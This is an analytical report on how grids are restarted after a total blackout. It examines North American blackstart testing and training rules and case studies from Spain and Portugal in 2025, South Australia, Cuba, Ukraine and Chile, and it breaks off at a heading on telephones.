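Winter storms have shown that a unit can pass this kind of test and still be unavailable in an emergency. During Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, more than 150 units designated for blackstart, totaling about 19,000 MW, had outages, according to NERC's 2025 study of blackstart readiness. Of these, 119 burned natural gas. The problem was worse in Texas during Winter Storm Uri the year before. Texas RE's *FERC NERC Blackstart Study Report* (2024) found that 82% of blackstart and next-start resources were unavailable during that storm. (Next-start resources are the stations that blackstart units would start first.) Neither storm caused a total blackout, but if one had, the operators' restoration plan would have relied on many generators they couldn't use.

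The Texas failures led to FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a joint study with NERC and its regional bodies. Elliott led to the 2025 study, which covers the rest of the contiguous United States. The 2025 team surveyed companies with gas-fired blackstart units. About half of these units can also burn another fuel, usually oil. Most companies with dual-fuel units run the blackstart test on the main fuel, and only a few had tried starting on the alternative. At least one unit has to start on gas before it can switch, so it couldn't start on oil if the gas supply failed in a blackout.

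Of the 79 companies that answered a question about gas contracts, 42% lacked firm ones for supply, pipeline transport or both, so they could be among the first to lose gas in a cold spell. Only three of the 11 reliability coordinators had criteria for how much backup fuel a unit must have and how long it must run. Most participants had not checked whether their oil supplier could deliver during a blackout. When choosing which station to start first, an operator would also need to know how long a blackstart unit can stand idle in freezing weather before it needs extra protection to start. The team found no clear criteria for this in restoration plans.

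These answers come from a survey rather than an audit, so the true position may be better or worse, but they make the three-year test look weak. The inquiry into Elliott had asked whether unannounced tests, like those used in Texas, would help, but none of the 2025 study's nine recommendations calls for them. The study team recommends that companies consider regular starts on the alternative fuel, in cold weather where practical, and accepts discussion exercises where companies can't test in winter.

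A generator operator must tell its transmission operator within 24 hours of any known change that affects a unit's ability to do its part in the plan, so the transmission operator can learn about a problem before the next test. The rule doesn't cover undiscovered problems, such as a frozen valve that nobody has tried to open.

### Training

System operators at a transmission company must have restoration training every year on five topics: the restoration plan and coordination with others, restoration priorities, building cranking paths, synchronising, and transferring balancing back to the balancing authority. NERC's drafters added the last topic so that operators would gain experience of every stage, including the return to normal control.

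The list leaves out several of the hardest parts of a restart, including working out which readings to believe, opening breakers across a dead grid and estimating how much power a street will draw after hours without it. A good instructor would cover these under "restoration plan", and many probably do. But a company could also comply by spending an afternoon on slides about the five topics, because the rule sets no minimum number of hours. The rule suggests a copy of the course material as evidence of this training and doesn't mention attendance records.

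Staff at the reliability coordinator also train every year, on their own coordinating role and on re-establishing the wider interconnection.

Requirements for people outside the control room are more precise but very small. Field switching crews must get two hours of restoration training every two calendar years, but only if the plan gives them unique tasks outside their normal work. A crew that would open the same breakers in a blackout as it opens every week may not qualify for the training, even though it might have to open dozens of them that day with no working phone and a battery running down. Power station staff who start blackstart units must also get at least two hours every two years, covering the restoration plan and their own start-up procedure.

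Two hours every two years is very little for a task that most of these people have never done in a real blackout. Station staff may get some more practice from the test held every three years, and NERC's 2025 study lists familiarity with start-up procedures as one reason to test. But a station that runs shifts around the clock will probably have only one crew on duty for the test, and the other crews will get at most a written account of it.

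The 2025 study's only recommendation specifically about operator training is to add extreme cold to existing simulator sessions. That would be useful, because operators who have practised only with generators that start on command haven't practised handling much of what went wrong during Winter Storms Elliott and Uri.

### What happens in a drill

Reliability coordinators have to hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations each calendar year. NERC counts all three equally, although operators learn different things from them. In a discussion exercise, people talk through what they would do. This costs little and can expose a missing phone number or a disagreement over who energises a line. But participants have no frequency to control, and a mistake has no consequences unless somebody notices it. In a simulator, a computer model calculates how the grid responds to each action, so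 an operator who connects too much load will see the frequency fall.

In a hypothetical simulator drill, the instructor announces that the whole area has lost power at six on a winter evening. Operators check that their phones work, find out which breakers are open and ring the power stations. Other staff or instructors answer the calls with scripted reports. One black start unit is ready, but a second won't start because its fuel line has frozen. The operators clear a path from the first unit to a larger station and energise the path in sections, watching the voltage.

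They then connect their first customers. The instructor has set this block to draw twice the planned load, to imitate cold load pickup, and the frequency settles too low. The operators must decide whether to raise the governor's set point, disconnect some of the load or simply follow the plan to the next step. Later they synchronise with a neighbouring company's island and agree who will control the frequency.

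Afterwards, the instructor goes through the recording with the operators. They look at when someone first noticed the low frequency, whether operators repeated instructions back correctly, and where they departed from the plan. This review is probably the most valuable part, because most operators will never get feedback from a real restart. EOP-006-3 doesn't mention a debrief.

The NERC rule also doesn't require each individual operator to take part. A coordinator has to invite each transmission operator and generator operator named in the restoration plans at least once every two calendar years. If a control room has five crews, sends one to each drill, and is invited only every second year, which is NERC's minimum, each crew will take part once in ten years. Many companies do more than this, and PJM requires yearly exercises.

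### Attendance or competence?

NERC's enforcement of these rules depends on whether reliability coordinators hold the required drills and training, not on how well operators perform. A coordinator that holds one drill in a year instead of two commits a moderate violation, and one that holds none commits a severe violation. If operators black out their own island three times during a drill, the coordinator commits no violation. It can also be penalised for leaving a topic out of its training, but not because its staff failed to learn it.

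General certification covers part of what operators must know. A separate standard, PER-003, requires the people at real-time control desks to hold a NERC certificate, which they earn by passing an exam that includes emergency operations and keep through continuing education. An exam can show that someone knows why a lightly loaded line raises voltage, but it is much weaker evidence that they could manage several such lines at once, with unreliable readings and four people on the phone.

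Another standard, PER-005-2, addresses operators' skills more directly. According to a draft NERC audit worksheet (2013), its basic requirement is a "systematic approach to training". Each company must list the real-time tasks that matter to reliability on its own system, train people for them, and verify at least once that each person can perform their assigned tasks. Some companies, including those that control lines with especially critical limits, must also use simulators or similar technology for emergency training.

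North American operators must demonstrate competence in restoration tasks if their company has put those tasks on its list, but only once unless the task changes. Someone who showed in 2018 that they could synchronise two islands can still count as competent in 2026 without having done it since. A single check is perhaps adequate for a task that operators perform every week, since daily work keeps the skill alive and colleagues would notice if it slipped. Daily work doesn't exercise the skills needed for a restart, so it neither maintains them nor lets colleagues notice if they slip.

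The present rules let a company count drills without learning whether its operators can restart the grid. Companies should have to find out, but there are good reasons not to fine them for failing a hard exercise. If a poor performance could lead to a penalty, companies would have an incentive to run easy drills, and operators would have less reason to admit mistakes in the debrief. Restorations are also difficult to judge, because a cautious crew and a quick one may both be right in different conditions.

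### Losing the control centre or the software

EOP-008-2, a North American standard that FERC groups with the restoration standards, requires a timed demonstration of how a company would handle the loss of a control centre. Coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators need a plan for moving to backup facilities and having them fully working within two hours. Every year they must test the plan, record how long the move takes and run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. A company that misses the two-hour limit will learn this from the test, whereas a restoration drill may not reveal a comparable problem.

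The test doesn't show whether operators can manage with fewer tools, because the backup site must also give them the tools to see the state of the grid, and they will normally find much the same screens there. FERC and NERC have studied restoration without SCADA or the EMS, but EOP-005-3 doesn't require anyone to practise it.

The restoration rules also don't mention decision-support software, such as a program that recommends which generator to start next or how much load to connect, so they allow it in drills and don't require any drill without it. A company could install software that works out the whole order of a restart, train its operators to follow the recommendations, run every drill with the software working and still cover all five training topics. Its operators might then be unable to build a cranking path or synchronise islands without the software's instructions.

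This gap is understandable in rules that NERC's board adopted in 2017, when such software was not an obvious concern, but it is more of a problem now. Under the rules, auditors check whether training on synchronising took place. An auditor could therefore see the same course material before and after the software arrived and find nothing wrong, even if the operators had stopped making the decisions themselves.

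### Rules in the EU and Great Britain

European rules have a similar structure. The EU's code on emergency and restoration, Regulation 2017/2196, requires generators that provide black start to test that capability at least every three years. Grid companies must review their restoration plans with computer simulations at least every five years. The code is more specific than NERC's rules about what to simulate: energising the restoration path, powering the auxiliary equipment at other stations, reconnecting demand and synchronising islands. It leaves live tests of parts of the plan largely to the grid company's judgment. A separate EU guideline on system operation requires grid companies to train and certify their control-room staff.

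Great Britain's Electricity System Restoration Standard, which the government set in 2021, requires the national grid operator to be able to restore 60% of demand in every region within 24 hours and all demand within five days. The operator must have this capability by 31 December 2026.

A target of this kind makes it harder to treat staff training as a formality. The grid operator can't switch off the country to test whether it would meet the target, so it has to rely on models, tests and exercises, and any model has to assume how fast people work. Suppose reaching 60% in one region takes 60 switching steps that crews must do one after another. At 15 minutes a step, they finish in 15 hours. If each step takes 25 minutes because the operators are out of practice or have to check every reading by phone, they need 25 hours and miss the target, even if every generator works as planned.

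## How did Spain and Portugal restart in April 2025?

Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, after the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's high-voltage grid companies, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) traces the final cascade to Granada, where 355 MW of wind and solar power disconnected. Within about 20 seconds, plants supplying another 727 MW in Badajoz and 928 MW across five provinces had disconnected. Generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more generators to disconnect. Frequency then fell, the peninsula lost synchronism with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24 no power was flowing over its links to France and Morocco. Relays cut off customers to stop the fall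 in frequency, but this could not correct the excessive voltage. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal lost 5,900 MW.

ENTSO-E's expert panel published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the panel's members, including one expert each from Red Eléctrica, REN and RTE, the Spanish, Portuguese and French grid companies. Experts from Austria and Hungary led the panel. The Spanish government finished its own inquiry in June 2025 and published a log of the restart. All times here are Spanish time, one hour ahead of Portugal.

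### Starting from neighbours and starting alone

*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, describes how the two countries began restoring power in different ways. Spain first used power from France and Morocco, and added black starts at some of its own stations. Portugal began with black starts at two stations and drew power from Spain later. This was largely because Portugal's only land neighbour is Spain, which had also lost power.

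Red Eléctrica and the power station owners had drawn up restoration plans for seven zones of mainland Spain. The plans relied on hydroelectric stations that could start without power from the grid. Gas-fired stations were to follow once an island, a section of the grid running separately from the rest, was stable.

Power from France reached Hernani, in the Basque Country, at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse. At 13:07 operators connected the first Spanish customers, a 31 MW block near Irun. The continental grid behind Hernani could easily supply the block, but an isolated grid would have needed about 620 MW of running generators under the common rule that limits each new block of load to 5% of running generation. Morocco energised the south at 13:04 and provided 100 MW of support. A second French connection reached Vic, in Catalonia, at 13:35.

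Portugal restarted much more slowly. REN asked for black starts at 12:35 and 12:43, according to the trade magazine PAC World. The stations were Castelo do Bode, which is hydroelectric, and Tapada do Outeiro, which burns gas. ENTSO-E (2025) reported that both had failed attempts before one succeeded at 16:11 and the other at 17:26. The customers near Irun had had power for three hours by the time the first Portuguese island was running.

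Portuguese operators also had to reconnect customers very slowly. *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*, by the Portuguese research institute INESC TEC, gives initial steps of about 5 MW. Under the 5% rule, that suits an island with 100 MW of running capacity. Reconnecting all the load Portugal had lost would take 1,180 such steps, so operators needed much larger islands, or a connection to a strong neighbouring grid, to go faster.

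Portuguese customers near the two stations got power back first. REN's *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025) described preparations to supply hospitals, security forces, airports and transport first as the grid grew.

### From separate islands to one grid

The islands formed over about five hours and most of them joined in the next two. The main steps were:

| Time | Islands and connections | Supply recovered |
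|---|---|---|
| 12:44 | Basque island begins from France | |
| 13:04 | Southern island begins from Morocco | 100 MW of Moroccan support |
| 13:07 | First customers reconnect near Irun | 31 MW |
| 13:35 | Catalan island begins from France | |
| 14:34 | Southern island disconnects and has to restart | |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear stations confirm outside power | |
| 15:14 | First Spanish thermal unit connects | 1 thermal unit |
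| 15:30 | Eight islands are running in Spain | |
| 16:11 | First Portuguese island begins | Steps of about 5 MW |
| 17:26 | Second Portuguese island begins | |
| 17:49 | Duero and Basque islands join | |
| 18:36 | Spain energises the first line to Portugal | |
| 18:43 | Asturias-Cantabria joins the Basque island | |
| 19:32 | Duero and southern islands join | |
| 19:40 | Central and southern islands join | |
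| 19:53 | Catalan and Basque islands join | |
| 21:20 | | 13 Spanish thermal units |
| 22:30 | | Nearly half of Spanish demand |
| 23:00 | 85 of REN's 89 substations have power | About 2.5 million Portuguese customers |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete | |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete | |
| 07:00 | | 99.95% of Spanish demand |

The figure of eight islands comes from Power Peak Digest, an industry publication, which calls them "black-start islands". The Spanish government's log gives no total but names seven islands, or eight counting a small one that operators formed at Ribarroja to supply another site's essential equipment. The count is therefore plausible, but "black-start" is misleading because the Basque, Catalan and southern islands all started with power from abroad.

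The completion times are more certain. ENTSO-E gives 00:22 for Portugal and about 04:00 for Spain. According to REN's *National grid stabilised* (2025), all its substations were restored just before 23:30 Lisbon time, or 00:30 in Spain. Red Eléctrica (2025) also says all its substations had power by 04:00. By these times, restoration took just under 12 hours in Portugal and about 15 and a half in Spain.

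Portugal probably finished first because its grid is much smaller and Spain helped it. The Duero island, in north-western Spain, was connected to France at 17:49, when it joined the Basque island. Power from France reached the substation at Aldeadávila, near the Portuguese border, at about 18:30. Six minutes later, Red Eléctrica energised a line from there to Pocinho in Portugal, which reconnected the Portuguese grid to the synchronous European grid.

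Red Eléctrica then added lines to the link one at a time, with two more in service by 19:58, a 400 kV line at 20:47, and seven lines carrying power between the countries by 22:33. The two Portuguese islands had run separately for a little over an hour after the second one started. If the Duero route had failed, operators would have had to keep rebuilding the Portuguese grid from two stations that had already failed to start at least once.

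### Half the demand took ten hours

The streets around a substation can still be without power after the substation has voltage. According to the Spanish government, voltage first has to reach the transmission substation. Red Eléctrica can release a block of capacity there once enough generation is available, and only after that can the distribution company connect customers.

Early announcements could make the restoration sound more advanced than it was. At about 17:00 Red Eléctrica announced that supply had returned to parts of ten Spanish regions, and roughly an hour later it added parts of four more, including Madrid. Yet nearly half of Spanish demand was still without power at 22:30. That time is uncertain, because the government's summary gives 22:30 for the halfway point, but in its log the halfway point appears after an entry for 23:32.

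Available generation was probably one of the main limits on the restart. Spain had one thermal unit connected at 15:14, 13 at 21:20, 21 at 23:32 and 31 at 03:09. As these units started and the islands joined, operators could reconnect larger blocks of demand, and they restored the second half of demand in about eight and a half hours.

Operators returned to automatic control in stages. At 00:06 they restarted the system that shares frequency corrections among Spanish generating companies, with only one company taking part. Others joined from 00:46. Red Eléctrica limited renewable generation until 07:03, by which time almost all customers had power. This is consistent with the usual caution about variable sources during a restart, although the peninsula normally gets much of its midday power from the sun.

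Reconnecting the last customers took longer. Some distributors reported finishing before midnight, and others only after midday on the 29th. Spain and Portugal moved from a state of emergency to a state of alert at 14:36, which the Spanish government treats as the time when all supply was restored.

### What went wrong

Several Spanish power stations that were required to provide a black start could not keep it stable. They joined the grid only after receiving power from another energized section, usually one connected to France or Morocco. The Spanish government found that this slowed the restoration of the grid's backbone.

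It is hard to learn much more from this finding because the inquiry relied on voluntary cooperation and respected requests for confidentiality. Of the 67 companies and other parties it consulted, only one gave unrestricted permission to publish its data. Six asked for confidentiality, three wanted to approve the text first and 57 gave no express permission. The passages that presumably name the stations and explain what happened are blank in the published report. Outsiders can't tell whether fuel, equipment, control settings or inexperienced staff were to blame. Each would call for a different remedy, so operators in other countries can't tell which one would prevent the same failure.

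Portugal's two stations also failed at first. Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reported failed starts and islands that had to be rebuilt. Power Peak Digest mentions lines that tripped repeatedly. These are ordinary hazards in a weak island, but neither account gives the cause of each trip.

Operators lost the island in southern Spain at 14:34, about 90 minutes after Morocco had first energised it. They waited for voltage from Morocco to return and started again. By then they had other islands running, so the loss set back only one region. This is a strong argument for building several islands at once, even when a neighbouring grid can help.

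Problems with individual lines caused smaller delays. At 21:39 operators tried to connect a second 400 kV line between Cartelle, in Galicia, and Lindoso, in Portugal, but a faulty breaker at Cartelle prevented it. They had connected the parallel line two minutes earlier, so Portugal kept its supply. The second line came into service at 02:37, after the repair. Another line, from Brovales to Alqueva, was out for maintenance when the blackout began. Crews had to hand it back before operators could energise it, and it did not return to service until 13:39 on the second day.

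Distributors had trouble with remote control and telephones. Several could not operate some of their substations from the control room, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to connect more load, so they had to send crews by road. Communications also failed at times between control rooms and crews, and in some cases between Red Eléctrica and the distributors. A distributor that can't hear from Red Eléctrica doesn't know how much load it may connect, so customers can remain without electricity even when there is enough to supply them.

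The inquiry doesn't say why remote control failed, but exhausted batteries are a plausible cause. If a substation had only the eight hours of battery backup common in North America, and nobody recharged the batteries, its control equipment would have stopped working at about 20:33, before half of Spanish demand had returned. Rural areas had a further disadvantage because their substations are far apart and each serves fewer people. A rural crew might drive for an hour to reconnect as many customers as a city crew could reach in minutes.

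### Who decided what to do next

Red Eléctrica led the restart of the Spanish transmission grid, and REN led Portugal's. They stayed in constant contact, and Red Eléctrica sent voltage across the border one line at a time. RTE supplied power from France, and ONEE supplied it from Morocco. Distributors reconnected customers within the limits the grid companies set. In an account carried by the public broadcaster RTP Madeira, the Portuguese distributor E-Redes said it restored its high-voltage network first, then medium and low voltage, in coordination with REN.

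Much of the restart followed a plan made beforehand. French power reached Portugal through "Duero-France", one of Spain's seven restoration zones. Operators had to improvise when black-start stations failed, the southern island disconnected, a breaker stuck or a control room lost contact with its crews.

The published logs record when a line came into service, but they don't show whether operators considered another route, how sure they were of their readings, or who chose to restart the southern island from Morocco instead of waiting for power from the north. Red Eléctrica (2026) marked the anniversary with a documentary in which its staff reconstruct the day. The company presents it partly as a tribute to the teams who restored supply, so it is useful testimony but not an independent assessment of their performance.

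Outside assessments of the restart are favourable. According to The Portugal News (2026), the expert panel called it rapid despite the unprecedented collapse. *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, from the German technology site heise online, says people considered a recovery in 16 hours a masterstroke. The Spanish government reports similar praise but concludes that working black-start stations and better remote control could have made the restart even faster.

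Skilled operators probably deserve much of the credit for this success, but circumstances helped them. Two neighbouring grids could supply power, and France's was part of one of the largest synchronised systems in the world. Demand was low on a mild spring day, which probably limited cold load pickup. The blackout came from a voltage collapse rather than a storm, so crews had no storm-damaged lines to repair. The same operators might have needed much longer in a cold January with France blacked out as well.

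### Voltage control before the collapse

Operators' decisions look less impressive in the half-hour before the blackout. Power on the Spanish grid began to swing about 0.6 times a second at 12:03, and a slower swing, about 0.2 times a second, followed at 12:19. Such oscillations can grow until equipment disconnects. Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed in advance by switching more lines into service, reducing the flow from Spain to France, and setting the direct-current link between the countries to carry a fixed amount of power.

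The measures reduced the oscillations, but they also left each line more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within its operating range but had less room to rise further, and in Spain the permitted maximum of 435 kV was already close to the level at which generators disconnect.

Operators also had shunt reactors to lower the voltage, but they had disconnected some of them because voltage was low during the oscillations. By 12:32, when voltage was rising, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. Operators had to switch each reactor by hand from the control room, and they did not have time to connect the rest. Only about 20 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the point of no return.

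After the oscillations, Red Eléctrica had also called for another thermal unit in the south to help control voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start. A generator in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. According to Gouverneur, another unit replaced it overnight, and on the morning of the 28th Red Eléctrica assessed the grid and decided that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day. That decision looks poor in hindsight, but it is harder to say whether a competent operator should have seen the danger.

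Red Eléctrica rejects blame for the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025) said that its daily calculations assumed generators would meet their voltage obligations. Red Eléctrica (2026) read the panel's final report as evidence that nothing attributable to the company led to the blackout. The panel did find that some conventional generators failed to absorb as much reactive power as required, and that renewable plants, under the rules of the time, didn't respond to voltage changes at all. But the report expressly avoids assigning liability, so it neither clears Red Eléctrica nor finds it liable. It also lists the manual operation of the reactors, which are part of Red Eléctrica's own grid, among the causes.

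During the 16-hour restoration, people had time to wait for voltage from a neighbouring grid, send a crew to a breaker and try a failed station again. They could do almost nothing in the 20 seconds of the collapse, when equipment that adjusts voltage automatically would have been much more likely to help. The Spanish government recommends such equipment, including synchronous compensators, which are spinning machines that continuously absorb or supply reactive power. These conventional automatic controls need no machine learning.

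### Was AI involved?

No published account of the restart appears to document any use of AI tools. The logs record switching, phone calls, remote control and people travelling to substations. In its cybersecurity advice, the Spanish government's report suggests AI-based firewalls and machine learning to strengthen network protection, though it found no sign that a cyberattack caused the blackout.

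Operators may have used forecasts made with machine learning, since grid companies forecast demand, wind and sunshine every day and don't always say how. But nothing published suggests that operators in either country had software that chose which island to build next. The restart is therefore useful evidence of what people can do with conventional tools, but it doesn't show whether AI would have made them faster or left them less prepared.

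### What the investigators want changed

The Portuguese government's *Blackout* (2026) counts 23 recommendations from the panel. Most concern the causes of the collapse, such as voltage control, oscillations and the settings at which generators disconnect. For restoration, the panel calls for work on black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. It also wants grid companies, distributors and large producers and consumers to coordinate more closely.

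The Spanish government has proposed updating the national restoration procedure to penalise power stations that fail to provide the black start service they are required to provide, and to let new technologies offer it. It would also have distributors include remote control and telecommunications in their investment plans, and require critical companies to keep a backup means of communication, such as satellite phones.

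Penalties would give station owners a reason to take black start seriously, but they apply only after a blackout, whereas a demanding test could find the fault beforehand. If the Spanish stations that failed had passed a recent test, the test was too easy, perhaps because it ended before the unit had to hold an island steady. If nobody had tested them recently, the problem was enforcement. The published evidence doesn't show which happened, and regulators should find out before they choose a remedy.

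Backup communications need their own power supply. In the April restart, equipment at the last Spanish substation to be energised would have had to run for more than 15 hours without the grid. PJM's eight-hour minimum for substations would not cover that, though its 24-hour requirement for control centres would. The crew that needs a satellite phone must also have it with them, and somebody in the control room must be ready to answer.

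Portugal's energy regulator ordered REN to contract two more hydroelectric black-start stations, Baixo Sabor and Alqueva, which AMAN Alliance reported were due to enter service on 1 January 2026. Having four stations would make REN less dependent on any one of them. But the original two also had contracts and still needed more than one attempt to start, so the new stations should have to show that they can carry real load in an island before REN relies on them.

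## What do operators do when units, communications or control software fail?

When equipment fails during a restart, operators fall back on another source of power, another phone or a person at the substation. Operators worked around failed black-start stations and a faulty breaker this way during the Iberian restart. The substitute is usually slower, and it may not work if it needs the same fuel, lines or phone network as what it replaces.

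### South Australia, 2016: a black-start station that didn't deliver

South Australia lost all its power at 16:18 on 28 September 2016 (eastern Australian time), after tornadoes damaged three transmission lines. AEMO runs the market and directs the grid in most of Australia. Its final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), describes six voltage dips in two minutes, which caused nine wind farms to cut their output by 456 MW in less than seven seconds. Power flow from Victoria then surged until the Heywood interconnector, the main link between the two states, disconnected, and about 850,000 customers lost supply.

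AEMO and ElectraNet, the local transmission company, first had to work out which lines were safe to energise. They began the restart at 16:30 with two sources of power, Victoria (through the Heywood interconnector) and Quarantine Power Station, which had a contract to start without the grid and help restart the much larger Torrens Island station.

Quarantine failed to do this, and AEMO traced the failure to the switching sequence used. The operators still had power from Victoria, so they continued with that. InDaily's *Blackout final report* (2017) quotes AEMO's estimate that Torrens Island could probably have been cleared to restart about an hour earlier if Quarantine had worked.

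At Mintaro, the other contracted station, an emergency diesel generator tripped soon after starting. AEMO found that this caused no delay, because the generator couldn't have restarted the large Torrens Island units by itself. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Black System Event Compliance Report* notes AEMO's advice that it would not have called on Mintaro that day anyway. The contract is still a concern, because a station that can't start the largest units is a poor backup if the first one fails.

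The first customers had power by 19:00. Operators had restored about 40% of the load that the damaged network could still supply by 20:30, and 80 to 90% by midnight. The last customers waited until 11 October while crews bypassed fallen lines. AEMO considered the time taken to restore most of the load to be normal compared with other recent restorations. The regulator found no specific breach of the rules in how AEMO handled the restoration.

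The fault at Quarantine was in a procedure, so a test that only checked whether the generator could run might well have missed it. AEMO says the station has since corrected the sequence and tested it. The failure delayed restoration by only about an hour because Victoria still had power and the interconnector was usable. If the storm had also brought down the Heywood line, operators would have had no working black start from either of the two contracted stations.

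### Cuba: restarting the same grid again and again

Cuba has had much more practice restarting its grid than almost any other country. Infobae's *La mayor central eléctrica de Cuba sufre su parón número 24* (2026) counts three national blackouts in 2024, two in 2025 and eight in 2026. The number of restart attempts is higher, because some failed partway. KSL's *Cuba grid collapses again; hurricane heaps on misery* reported a fourth collapse within 48 hours in October 2024, as Hurricane Oscar struck, but Infobae counts that month's collapses as one blackout.

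An electrical island can collapse while operators are still building it, as happened in Cuba in August 2026. The national grid went down late on Sunday 2 August. By Monday afternoon, operators had an island running across the west of the country, from Pinar del Río to Cienfuegos. An official quoted in Reuters' *M008-CUBA APAGON TOTAL* (2026), the script of a video report, said that a unit at Jaruco and another at Santa Cruz then dropped out because of bad weather, and the whole electrical island collapsed.

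Reuters' *Cuba’s power grid collapses again during restoration efforts after nationwide blackout* (2026) reported that state television blamed the collapse on "a fluctuation". The state power company, UNE, said the weather had affected the transmission network. EFE's *Cuba sufre otro apagón nacional en menos de 24 horas* (2026) counted the collapse as the year's seventh national blackout.

Operators started again with the units at Boca de Jaruco and sent power to two substations, Guanabacoa and Diezmero. UNE declared the grid restored at 11:35 on Tuesday, about a day and a half after the first collapse (Castillo, 2026, *The Cuban Electric Company Announces Restoration of National Power Grid*). A small electrical island can survive the loss of one generator if operators keep enough reserve, but losing two at once is much harder to survive. The published accounts don't include how much reserve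 this island had.

#### Practice can't replace fuel

The most recent total collapse these sources report was in Cuba on 18 September 2026, after a fault on a 220 kV line between Matanzas and Cienfuegos. In RTP's *Cuba restabelece rede elétrica após oitavo apagão geral do ano* (2026), UNE's dispatch chief, Lisner Cruz, said reconnecting the grid was so difficult because Cuba had no fuel for some of its thermal stations. Operators could use only the stations that burn domestic oil and gas, plus solar power, which the weather had reduced. They had to energise substations province by province before joining the provinces.

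Sources differ on how long this took. RTP gives about 32 hours until every province had supply. Infobae's *Nueva falla en una línea de transmisión dejó al oriente de Cuba* (2026) gives 14 hours and 45 minutes, citing the news site CiberCuba. The two may have used different end points, since connecting the main grid is not the same as supplying every province. The same Infobae article says the 16 March blackout lasted 29 hours and 29 minutes. Reuters' *Cuba begins recovery efforts after second grid collapse in a week* (2026) reported that the grid collapsed again five days after that blackout began, following trouble at a power station in Nuevitas.

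RTP reports that a restart in Cuba normally takes more than 30 hours, about twice as long as Spain needed for a much larger grid. Cuban operators have probably carried out more real black starts in the past two years than most control rooms will in a generation, but they can't make up for missing fuel or keep a worn-out station running through experience alone. The Antonio Guiteras station, the largest in the country, had stopped 24 times by 22 October 2026. On one of those occasions, its automatic control system tripped the unit two days after it returned from a week of repairs.

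Practice may still matter, since the same restarts might have taken longer or failed more often without it. Testing this would require comparing crews with different amounts of practice on grids in similar condition, and Cuba and Spain differ in too many ways for that.

Cuba's grid remained weak after September. On 10 October, the loss of one line separated five eastern provinces from the rest of the grid. 14ymedio's *Nueva desconexión parcial del sistema eléctrico nacional deja a Pinar del Río* reports another partial disconnection, in the west, on 27 October. The Rio Times' *Cuba Outages Persist as Plant Unit Due Back* (2026) cites UNE figures showing that customers were cut off for lack of generation during all 24 hours of 30 November. At 06:00 the next morning, UNE had 978 MW available for a demand of 2,173 MW. A grid this short of power has almost no reserve, so one more failure can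 easily undo a restart.

### Ukraine and Chile: when the control system fails

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the networks of three Ukrainian distribution companies and used the companies' own control systems to open breakers remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also erased computers and corrupted the devices that carried commands to substations, so operators couldn't simply close the breakers again from their screens. At one company, bogus calls jammed the telephone line that customers used to report outages.

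The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, and restored supply within about six hours. They then had to run parts of their networks with limited automation for months. Restoring supply was much easier than a black start because the transmission grid behind the substations was still live, and crews didn't have to balance an island or synchronise anything. But it required breakers that people could operate on site, and staff who knew how to operate them.

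Chile had a nationwide blackout on 25 February 2025, after a 500 kV line in the north disconnected. Most customers had power again by the next morning. The national grid coordinator reportedly attributed part of the delay in restoring power to a failure in the SCADA system of Transelec, the country's largest transmission company. Staff had to operate equipment on site at some substations because remote control was unavailable. It is unclear how many hours this added to the restoration, but the case is closer than Ukraine's to what worries restoration planners, because operators faced a dead grid and a faulty control system at the same time.

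### Restoring a grid without SCADA or the EMS

The Ukrainian attack was one reason US regulators studied this combination. FERC (2017), working with NERC and its regional bodies, asked eight companies how they would restart after a blackout if they had also lost SCADA, the EMS or the data they exchange with other control centres. The industry calls the study PRASE, for "Planning Restoration Absent SCADA or EMS".

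All eight companies said they could still carry out their restoration plans. The study team chose them partly because it considered them competent, and it sought companies that had been through storms or earlier blackouts. It reviewed their documents and visited them but didn't watch them restart a grid without their screens, so the results reflect what well-prepared companies believe they can do. An average company may be less ready.

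Their confidence is plausible for the early steps. Black-start units and the stations they start next can run without the company's SCADA system. Specially trained staff synchronise islands at the substation. Power station staff can read and control frequency at the plant and report it to the control room by phone. If the unit holding an island's frequency lost its digital controls, the companies would use another generator to control frequency or rely on a different island.

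Adding load would take more work. The control room, power station and substation have to coordinate each block, and operators would learn its effect on voltage from someone reading a meter. Later stages would be harder still because there are more lines to watch. Some companies might keep their islands separate for longer so that a second collapse would affect a smaller area, especially if they suspected a cyberattack and didn't know whether they had removed the cause.

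The companies estimated that full restoration after a widespread blackout could take more than a day even with working software, and would probably take longer without it. The study gives no figure for how much longer.

Without SCADA, collecting readings by phone would take up some of the operators' time. Suppose 40 substations each phone in their readings every half hour, and each call takes three minutes, including repeating the numbers back. Those calls would total two hours in every half hour, enough to keep four people on the phone without a break. A typical reading would be about 15 minutes old when an operator used it, whereas SCADA normally refreshes readings every few seconds.

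#### Staff

The companies said they had enough people, but they would need to use staff who don't normally work in substations. Line crews and construction workers could take meter readings, which would free the more skilled switching crews to move on to the next site. One company had chosen base substations to staff around the clock and planned inspection routes from each. Another had arranged helicopters in case roads were impassable.

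Control rooms would also need extra people to work out the state of the grid from phone reports. Some companies appoint "pinners", who mark the state of each line on a paper map with coloured pins. One company has a "communicator", who organises the readings before passing them to the operators. Operators also keep conversion tables at hand, because substation meters usually show amperes while operators use megawatts.

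People in the field would work 12-hour shifts, or up to 16 hours in an emergency. Many substations have no food, water or toilet, and nearby hotels may have no power. FERC recommends that companies arrange food, shelter and transport beforehand and include field crews and control-room support staff in restoration training.

#### Telephones

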